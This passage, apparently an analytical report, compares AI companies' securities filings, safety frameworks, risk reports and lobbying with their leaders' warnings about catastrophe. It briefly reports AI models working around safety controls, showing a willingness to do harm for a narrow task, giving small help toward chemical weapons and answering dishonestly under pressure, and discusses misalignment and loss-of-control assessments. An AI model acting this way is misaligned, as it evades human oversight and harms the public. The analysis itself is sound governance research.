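SoftBank is harder to compare because it is listed in Tokyo and reports its risks under Japanese rules, so Item 105 doesn't apply to it and the large American studies don't cover it. Its exposure to AI is very large. It reported a profit of about ¥2.5 trillion for July to September 2025, mostly because OpenAI's valuation rose. Its founder, Masayoshi Son, is better known for promising superintelligence than for warning about it. In June 2024 he told shareholders that AI 10,000 times smarter than people could arrive within ten years, which gives those who believe him good reason to ask who will control it.

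### Do the investors pass on the warnings?

Microsoft and Amazon don't, at least in the risk factors where such a warning would belong.

Microsoft warned that the partners that supply its AI might change their priorities or contracts, that it might lose access to their technology, and that they might buy less of its cloud computing than it expects. All of these would cost Microsoft money, and an accident with a partner's model could cause any of them, but Microsoft didn't list an accident as a possible cause. Elsewhere it noted that it has "limited ability to control or influence third parties" with which it has arrangements. This matters much more than it would for most partners if the partner is OpenAI, whose chief scientist doubts that anyone can safely keep growing models at full speed for much longer.

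Amazon warned in general terms that the risks of businesses it buys or invests in may "differ from or be more significant than" those of its other businesses. That is true of Anthropic, but it would be just as true of a grocery chain. Amazon could have said in one sentence that it owns a large stake in Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly estimated a 25% chance that AI goes very badly. Amodei gave that estimate almost five months before Amazon filed.

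Much like Amazon, Alphabet warned that the value of its investments might fall because of their performance, exchange rates, regulation or the stock market, and it didn't name any of the companies it has invested in.

The investors have some reasonable excuses. Extinction would wipe out every company's shares, so the worst risk isn't specific to them. The developers' warnings are also public, and Amazon filed its report eight months before Anthropic included any of its own warnings in a prospectus.

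The stakes also matter less to the investors than the profits make it seem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one of Anthropic's models causes an accident that destroys Anthropic but leaves the rest of the economy standing. Amazon's pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake were as much as $70 billion in the first half of 2026, and a 5% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $3.5 billion. Amazon earns about that much every two weeks, excluding the Anthropic gains. The expected loss would actually be higher, because the whole stake is worth more than six months of gains and Anthropic is also a major customer for Amazon's data centers. But a lawyer could reasonably tell Amazon that the risk isn't yet material to a company of its size.

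This argument is weaker for Microsoft, which owns about 25% of OpenAI and has committed $13 billion to it, according to Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-K FY2026* (2026). In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $35.8 billion, or $35.3 billion without OpenAI. The effect on growth was larger, as profits rose 31% with OpenAI and 22% without it. Microsoft evidently thinks its shareholders need to see how OpenAI affects its earnings, and it's hard to see why they wouldn't also want to know what OpenAI's leaders fear.

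Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that when a listed company invests very large sums in a private developer, the developer's troubles can hurt the listed company's shareholders, who have no filings from the developer to read. The prospectus partly solves this for Amazon's and Alphabet's shareholders, if they think to look for it. Microsoft's shareholders still have nothing equivalent for OpenAI.

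### The scores

The table compares the two builders with the leader who has been most concerned, and the two investors with the head of the developer they fund. Meta's column uses the company's 2024 wording, which is stronger than its 2026 remarks on superintelligence.

| Point | Alphabet and Hassabis | Meta and Zuckerberg | Microsoft and OpenAI's Altman | Amazon and Anthropic's Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
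| Harm | Partial: "broad effects on society" | Partial: cyberattacks and threats to safety, but not bioweapons | Partial: harm to "society", but not loss of control | Omitted |
| Cause | Partial: its own tools and unforeseen uses, but not deceptive AI | Match: misuse by others | Partial: poor practices by Microsoft or others | Omitted |
| Likelihood | Neither gives one | Neither gives one | Neither gives one | Omitted |
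| Timing | Omitted | Neither gives a date | Neither gives a date | Omitted |
| Safeguards | Partial: may not catch every failure | Partial: can't control how others use its models | Partial: may be inadequate | Omitted |
| Who is hurt | Partial: society, but mostly the company | Partial: the public, but mostly the company | Partial: society, but mostly the company | Omitted |

The rating "Partial" is generous in several cells of the table. Microsoft's phrase about harm to society could include human extinction, but it could also include a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, and nothing in the passage suggests that Microsoft was thinking of extinction.

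None of the filings contradicts a leader's public statements. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft acknowledged that their precautions might fail, and none of them told investors that AI was safe.

### What the large studies counted

These few companies may be unrepresentative, and choosing different sentences from their filings might change the picture. Two studies from 2025 cover far more filings, though in less detail.

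Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched 30,000 annual reports from more than 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot", and found over 110,000 matches. To check the search, they read 385 randomly chosen matches, and only two were not about AI.

The share of companies that mentioned AI anywhere in the report rose from 13% for 2020 to 19% for 2022, then jumped to 35% for 2023 and 51% for 2024. The share that mentioned it among their risk factors grew faster, rising sevenfold from 2022 to 2024 to 43%. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 explains much of the timing, but the SEC was also warning companies about their AI disclosures in 2024.

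They also found that 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. The warnings from the 26% may be sincere, since a bank that doesn't use AI can still lose money to criminals who do. Or the companies' lawyers may have seen similar warnings in other filings and added them to be safe.

The researchers then read the 2024 filings of 50 companies. They chose the ten largest American technology companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, along with 20 companies picked at random and 20 that had listed AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. Two people independently labeled each of 444 sentences and agreed on the main categories between 82% and 96% of the time. The technology companies averaged 17 sentences on legal risks from AI, 11 on competition and 8 on harms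 that matter to society, such as fraud, bias and unreliable systems.

Besides dangerous capabilities, the subjects missing from the 50 filings include job losses, damage to the environment and the risks of many AI systems interacting. Mass unemployment is one of Amodei's main fears, and a swarm of interacting agents hacked Hugging Face less than two years after the filings.

The complaint that large technology companies rarely admit their own part in AI's dangers seems a little harsh for the newest filings, though it fits Meta better than Microsoft or Alphabet. Microsoft wrote that its own models and training methods may be flawed, and Alphabet wrote about its own tools.

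Strauss and colleagues studied Form 8-K, which a listed company files within four business days of an important event such as a merger or bankruptcy. If annual reports carry companies' standing warnings, bad news about AI should appear first in 8-Ks. The researchers gathered 7,856 such filings about AI from 1,741 companies, covering November 2022 to September 2025. They could extract text from 7,440, and GPT-5 nano, a small AI model, classed the tone of 66.6% of these as positive, 18.4% as negative and 15.1% as neutral. Most of the filings were about contracts, financial results and other commercial news, and safety rarely came up.

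The five big American technology companies filed only 56 of them in almost three years, while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Amazon filed 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9.

The finding that two-thirds were positive doesn't show that companies are especially optimistic about AI without a comparison to 8-Ks on other subjects, where the share might well be similar. The form's list of reportable events includes signing a major contract but has no entry for an AI failure, so good news is to be expected. Tone is also a poor measure of risk, because a disappointing sales figure is negative but has nothing to do with safety.

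### What a count can't show

Word counts can show when and how far a topic has spread across 30,000 annual reports, more than anyone could read. The jump after 2022 is far too large to be an accident of the search terms. Counts can also provide evidence about what companies leave out. If ten of the world's most valuable technology companies wrote hundreds of sentences about AI risk and none concerned dangerous capabilities, the omission is probably deliberate, or at least habitual.

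But a count treats very different sentences alike. A search for "superintelligence" would count Meta's quarterly report as mentioning it among the company's risk factors, although the sentence is about unfavorable publicity. A search for "artificial intelligence" in Amazon's report would find a sentence on the supply of graphics chips. The researchers could also have missed sentences that used only "superintelligence", because they searched for "artificial general intelligence" but not for that term. A count also can't show whether the company blames itself or others, how likely it thinks the harm is, or whether the author believed the statement.

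Allmendinger and colleagues avoided part of the problem by checking filings against actual incidents, so their results are better evidence of disclosure quality than a rising percentage is.

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to require companies to report on AI much as they now report on cybersecurity. Since the end of 2023, a listed company has had to report a serious cyberattack on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe each year how it manages such threats. Microsoft first described the stolen emails in one of these reports, in January 2024, which is some evidence that the rule produces specific disclosures. Strauss and colleagues propose a similar Form 8-K entry for AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans, and a standing section on AI in the annual report.

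Their proposal would require a company to report an incident based on its effect on operations, customers or finances. They present this as an advantage over rules based on a model's capabilities, since investors and courts already understand business losses. The proposal would probably have forced OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack if OpenAI had been a listed company. But it would not require a developer to tell investors that its newest model had proved able to help someone make a biological weapon, as long as nobody had yet used it to do so.

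## Do model reports and safety policies say more than the filings?

Developers write far more about dangerous capabilities in their technical reports than in their securities filings. None of the 50 annual reports that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read closely covered them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It opens with the question of whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

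But system cards cover models that companies have already built, while their leaders' gravest warnings are about future systems. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the two.

### What the safety policies count as a catastrophe

Each developer defines a catastrophe in its safety policy, and the definitions differ enormously.

| Developer and version | Harms covered | Threshold | Loss of control or extinction |
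|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes work; automated research | The most severe harms; no number | Both, as "existential threats" and misaligned AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Loss of control, as a danger of self-improving AI |
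| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; AI that undermines human control | "Severe" harm; no number | Loss of control |
| Meta, February 2025, replaced in April 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; since 2026, loss of control | Devastating, large-scale and possibly irreversible harm; no number | Loss of control, since 2026 |
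| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; attacks on critical infrastructure; loss of control | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Loss of control |

Only Anthropic's definition includes the end of humanity. In a footnote to its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says it means harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and isn't using any legal definition. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, also counted existential risk as catastrophic, but the definition OpenAI adopted in 2025 doesn't mention it.

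Anthropic's threshold for catastrophe, like OpenAI's, is far above California's, which makes it easier to conclude that the risk is low. For new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold is damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19, which killed more than seven million people by official counts. So when Anthropic calls catastrophic risk low, it excludes much that most people would call catastrophic.

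Anthropic also leaves cyberattacks out of the main dangers it assesses under its policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this odd, though he understood the argument that a cyberattack alone isn't catastrophic enough. The omission seems odder given that Dario Amodei's most specific public warning is about a swarm of agents taking over the internet. Anthropic does test its models' hacking skills and reports the results at length. It also covers cyberattacks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written for regulators.

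The policies change often. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) voluntary, and by July 2026 it had issued nine versions, five of them that year. In the first, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Under the new version, it publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its models, including those only its staff use.

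The six-week training delay that Amodei announced on November 30 was therefore his company's choice. Early versions of the policy could have required a pause.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk, roughly the risk that a model doing important work takes harmful actions nobody asked for, rose slightly between October 2025 and April 2026. In October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic used almost the same words in February. In April it rated the risk from its new Mythos Preview model as very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it would have to speed up its safety work to keep risks low.

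In June Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card that gave the risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" later in the document. The error was trivial, but it suggests that readers can learn little from either label without numbers. In July Anthropic also rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low".

On August 14 Anthropic raised the rating to "low". In the September card, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, which it later also disclosed in its prospectus. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company traced the incidents partly to two habits of its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and wrote that it had described both in earlier system cards. The testers had therefore seen the habits and still judged the risk very low. The incidents showed that this judgment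 was too confident, which is a reason to treat the next one with some caution.

In its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic supports the new rating by arguing that its models probably lack strong covert abilities and that the misbehavior it knows about would do little harm on average. It also thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment throughout its behavior that the company's tests missed. If such a model did exist, Anthropic thinks its precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

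The company is therefore relying mostly on the worst case not arising. Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means a 2% chance and "somewhat likely" means that the precautions work 60% of the time. The chance that the worst case arises and the precautions fail would then be 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%, or 1 in 125. The risk of catastrophe could be far smaller, because the model would also need the ability and the opportunity to cause one. Still, a risk described as "low" could be higher than anyone would accept from an airline.

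Anthropic admits that it could be wrong about several steps in its reasoning. It warns that models might suddenly change in their abilities and tendencies as they get larger, and that some kinds of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It has also reported rare cases of its models working around safety controls, and weak evidence that its September model may be harder to monitor.

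The August report also covers an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests can no longer measure improvements in its models.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the August section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review fairly light because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's trust, which can ask for an outside review of the report itself,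 hadn't done so.

### Weapons and automated research

Anthropic's conclusions about weapons have clearer grounds than its conclusion about misalignment, because testers can measure whether a model helps with weapons. A model crosses the first of Anthropic's two thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

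Anthropic treats its September model as having crossed the first threshold, although it says it can't be fully sure. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. On a test of laboratory virology it scored 0.58, while human experts scored 0.22.

The company concluded that the model hadn't crossed the second threshold. Biologists who tried to use it for weapons work gave it a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time, and none rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. It made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guessed doses and yields as real figures, and kept returning to the same design. But in another exercise, graders couldn't reliably tell the work of general biologists using the model from that of specialists using it, and seven of nine participants said they couldn't have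 done the task without the model. This suggests that the model is narrowing the gap between ordinary biologists and experts, even if it hasn't brought them level with the best specialists.

Anthropic considers the risk of known weapons low because of its safeguards, chiefly classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests as they arrive. It listed classifiers among its protections in February, when it rated the risk "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed in August that the classifiers hadn't run on its contractors' conversations with its models between May 2025 and April 2026. The figure of 133 million may overstate the danger, since the contractors were working for Anthropic and the total doesn't show how many asked about weapons. But the February rating relied on classifiers with a large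 gap in coverage, and nobody outside the company could have known. By September Anthropic's rating for known weapons had risen from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's assessment of the risk from automated research has been the most disputed. In February it said there was a "very low" risk that its models would dramatically speed up research and so lead to other dangers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this, even though METR had seen additional nonpublic material.

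One sign Anthropic looks for is AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. In September, it saw no such doubling and judged its model to be well below its own researchers. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites this estimate and objects strongly to Anthropic's decision that its newest model hadn't crossed the threshold, though he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low. More broadly, he complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition, without saying in advance which score would have changed its mind.

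The central estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2, so whether Anthropic crossed it depends on small choices about measurement. Anthropic makes those choices itself, and it would face extra safety rules if it had crossed. A week before the new model's release, Anthropic warned investors in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently" reach the threshold. On this point, it was at least as frank in the filing as in the system card.

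### How the other developers judge their models

OpenAI classes each model by its ability in each category of danger, but doesn't give an overall rating of catastrophic risk. Under its April 2025 framework, "High" means a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" means it could open new ones. In August 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical weapons as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

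A year later, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had committed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Saying it can't rule out Critical is therefore much more serious than giving a precautionary High rating, though readers still have to infer what it implies about the chance of a catastrophe.

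Google DeepMind also measures its models against set levels of ability. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached any of its critical levels, although the model's hacking scores had passed an early warning line below one of them. In April 2026 Meta reported that its Muse Spark model was within safe margins in every category of extreme risk that it measured. These findings cover particular tests, and neither company drew a general conclusion from them about how dangerous its work is.

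xAI's approach to loss of control is the strangest. Its August 2025 framework uses a test called MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, and sets a limit of dishonest answers less than half the time. In November 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4.1 was dishonest in just under half of its answers, so it passed. Honesty matters for control, since people can't oversee a system that lies to them. But it's hard to see why a model that lies 49% of the time would be under control and one that lies 51% of the time wouldn't.

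### How "low" and a 10% chance can both be true

Amodei's January 2026 essay was about AI that he thought might be a year or two away. A few weeks later, Anthropic reported that two of its models had, in some tests, knowingly given small amounts of help toward making chemical weapons, but it still judged the danger to be low. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) discussed the essay and the report together. The two are easy to reconcile because the report, unlike the essay, was about models already in use.

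Anthropic explains the difference in its February report. It would consider dangerous sabotage "very unlikely" if its models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people checked everything closely. It would consider sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with "very little human oversight", like senior employees, though this would also depend on the models' goals and how well people monitored them. By October, the company was telling investors that AI systems were already acting with less oversight.

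The harm Anthropic is assessing here is that its model might raise the odds of some later catastrophe, and it gives a rise of 50% as an example. Suppose the odds are already 10%, so that successful sabotage would raise them to 15%, and the present model has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding. The model then adds 0.005 × 5 percentage points, or 0.025 points, to the odds. Anthropic could honestly call that contribution very low even though the calculation starts from a 10% chance of disaster.

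A "very low" risk rating can also be consistent with warnings of catastrophe if the risk rises with each new model. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months, and the current one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe before its successor arrives. "Very low" is a fair description of that chance. If it doubles with every model, the tenth has a chance of about 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe over the whole five years is about 10%.

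Finally, a leader's estimate of catastrophic risk covers every developer, including rivals he may fear even if he trusts his own company completely. Anthropic's reports distinguish the risk that its own systems add from the risk if all developers had similar models and precautions.

Evan Hubinger seems to hold both views. He was one of two internal reviewers of the October 2025 report that found very low risk, and he didn't apply his later estimate of more than 10% to current models.

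A report and a forecast would contradict each other if a leader said that a model already in use might cause the disaster. Amodei came fairly close to this when he put the danger of an internet takeover only 6 to 12 months away. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade ten weeks after the last one. At that pace, his warning is about a model two to five upgrades away, which weakens the excuse that leaders are talking about the distant future.

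Ratings that stayed flat would also contradict the leaders' warnings. In the doubling example, the ninth model has about a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. If the developer still called that "very low" while its leaders stood by their 10% estimate, either the rating or the estimate would be misleading. Anthropic has raised its rating once, which fits a growing danger, but without numbers nobody can check whether it has raised it enough.

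A promise can also conflict with a forecast. If a company pledges never to build a model without adequate safeguards, and its chief executive thinks there is a 10% chance that the company's own models will cause a disaster, he is allowing for the chance that the company will break its pledge or misjudge which safeguards are adequate. This would have been awkward for Anthropic under its old policy, but it is less so now that the company has dropped its promise to stop.

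### What the law requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must follow the safety frameworks they publish and release a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

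The law's list of ways a model might cause a catastrophe includes evading the control of its developer or user, as long as the resulting harm could pass the law's threshold.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to any particular document, so it could in principle cover a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It also concerns risk from the company's "frontier models", which the law defines as models that someone has already trained, so a forecast about superintelligence in 2030 probably falls outside it. A company can be punished for dishonestly rating the risk of its current model, but the law hardly addresses differences between that rating and a leader's fears about future models.

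The contractor chats show how hard the ban might be to apply. A statement that classifiers protect a model is misleading if the classifiers weren't running on millions of conversations. But if the staff who prepared the February report didn't know that, they could claim good faith, and Anthropic itself later disclosed the problem. A court would have to decide whether it was reasonable for them not to check.

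Anthropic treats its Frontier Compliance Framework, not its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, as its response to these laws. Breaking a promise in the policy therefore wouldn't by itself violate the legal duty to follow the published framework, but a misleading claim about catastrophic risk would be illegal in either document.

Companies can redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic gave similar reasons for redacting its April risk report, saying that some passages could help people misuse its models and others were commercially sensitive.

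New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law more closely. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

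The code mainly gives information to regulators. A signatory sends its full safety framework and model reports to the Commission's AI Office. It publishes only summaries, and only where these would help others assess or reduce the risk. The summaries can leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken the company's safeguards. European officials may therefore know much more than the public about how a developer rates its own models.

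By early December 2026 no government seems to have brought a public case under any of the three regimes. The closest was a February 2026 complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI had classed its GPT-5.3-Codex model as High in hacking, and the group argued that it released the model without the precautions against misalignment that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that those precautions applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was unclear. If vague wording is a good defense, companies have a reason to write vague frameworks, as securities lawyers have long had with risk factors.

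### The technical documents on the six points

The table compares each developer's policy and model reports with what its best-known leader has said. The documents are the dated versions described above.

| Point | Anthropic and Amodei | OpenAI and Altman | Google DeepMind and Hassabis | Meta and Zuckerberg | xAI and Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Match: existential threats, though cyberattacks aren't a main category | Partial: thousands of deaths; loss of control as a secondary worry | Match: weapons and loss of control | Match: biological weapons | Partial: loss of control, but not the end of humanity |
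| Cause | Match: misuse or misaligned models | Match: its own models, including self-improving ones | Match: misuse or AI that undermines control | Match: misuse by others | Match: misuse or the AI itself |
| Likelihood | Partial: "low" for present models, nothing for later ones | Neither gives one | Neither gives one | Neither gives one | Omitted |
| Timing | Omitted: present models only | Neither gives one | Omitted | Neither gives a date | Omitted |
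| Safeguards | Match: enough for now, must improve faster | Partial: judged model by model | Partial: judged model by model | Partial: within "safe margins" | Partial: passes its own test |
| Who is hurt | Match: the public | Match: the public | Match: the public | Match: the public | Match: the public |

Every entry in the table's bottom row matches the leaders' warnings, whereas the securities filings mostly described harm to the company. The documents also attribute the harm to roughly the same causes as the leaders do. They give as little detail about likelihood and timing as the filings, which is harder to excuse here. Item 105 doesn't require a company to estimate the odds of a disaster, but the purpose of a risk report is to assess risk, and Anthropic's staff evidently have opinions about the odds.

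xAI has the widest gap. Musk thinks humans are unlikely to be in charge in ten years, and his company's published limit for loss of control is a model that lies less than half the time.

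## What do the companies and their investors tell lawmakers?

When a company writes to lawmakers about a bill, it has to state which rules it would accept. These letters are a useful check on its leaders' warnings, because accepting a costly rule is harder than giving an interview.

### The letters on California's bills

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers that spent more than $100 million training a model to hire outside auditors, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

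OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules. Wiener replied that Kwon hadn't criticized any of the bill's provisions. Meta and Google also wrote letters opposing it.

Anthropic said it would support the bill only if the legislature amended it. Its main aim was to stop the state from suing a developer over poor safeguards before a catastrophe happened, because it thought officials didn't yet know enough to prescribe the right precautions. The legislature largely agreed, though the attorney general could still ask a court to halt something dangerous. Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and warned that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three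 years. Elon Musk also backed the bill, in a post on X. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

Anthropic's amendment suits some catastrophes better than others. The threat of a later lawsuit may make a company more careful about an accident that could kill a thousand people, but it can't do much to prevent extinction. A company that fears both needs rules that apply before any harm occurs.

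SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law, was a much easier bill to support. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic pointed out that it and several rivals already published safety policies, and argued that without a law they might face growing pressure to disclose less. That is a good reason for the law, but Anthropic was mostly accepting duties it already performed. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that August, asking the state to treat companies as compliant if they had joined the EU's code of practice or agreed to federal testing.

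The two companies disagreed again in 2026 over an AI safety bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic's head of state government relations said the bill "raises the bar on AI safety", while OpenAI objected to it in letters to lawmakers and suggested a requirement like one in an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

### What they told the White House in 2025

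In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, which was meant to strengthen American dominance in AI. This goal gave companies good reason to stress competition, and most did.

| Company | Main danger in its submission | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with biological weapons and other threats to national security | Government testing of models, tighter chip exports, better security at AI companies |
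| OpenAI | Losing the lead to China | A voluntary partnership with the government, and relief from state laws |
| Google | Rules that hold back innovation | One national framework in place of state laws, and limits on developers' liability |

Of the companies, Anthropic came closest to matching its leaders' public warnings. It reported that its newest model had become worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel laureates by late 2026 or early 2027. But even Anthropic mainly asked for government action and said little about what the law should require of the company itself.

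OpenAI's submission is harder to reconcile with its letter on SB 1047. In that 2024 letter, the company told Wiener that the federal government should set safety rules. Seven months later, when the federal government asked for its views, OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement that would also protect it from state regulation.

Google complained that policymakers had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". This fits Sundar Pichai's speech at the Paris summit a month earlier, but not Demis Hassabis's warnings.

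### Anthropic's framework and its confidential bill

Anthropic's requests became much stronger during 2026. In January, Amodei still thought transparency laws were "the right place to start", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In June, he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A framework the company published at the same time would let governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and fine developers in proportion to their worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

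Anthropic also circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

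The word "imminent" conflicts most with Amodei's warnings. In September he said AI agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. The damage he feared is far above the bill's threshold, and the bill lists both cyberattacks and loss of control. But a judge could reasonably hold that a danger that far off isn't imminent. The government could wait to go to court until a developer had built the more capable model, but it would then have to prove its case when speed mattered most.

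The draft would also make that case hard to win. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

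Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. But Anthropic's draft has no licenses or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they examine. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft also wouldn't let the department set or update safety standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim still found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including the provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

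Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a translation of the June framework, meant for discussion, and didn't include everything the company wanted. He said the damage threshold was taken directly from California law, and that a court should apply "a meaningful standard" because the power to halt a model could be abused. But he accepted that the standard mustn't be so high that the government never uses the power, and he promised to rewrite the section on state laws.

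*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply at length and rejects most of it. Cimino had compared the court process to emergency orders over workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz answers that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He thinks Anthropic is putting its business interests first.

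Hashim gives some weight to a more charitable explanation, that Anthropic feared the government. The Pentagon had labeled the company a security risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, so Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. But that doesn't explain the self-certified evaluators, or why the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, when the states hadn't done anything to Anthropic.

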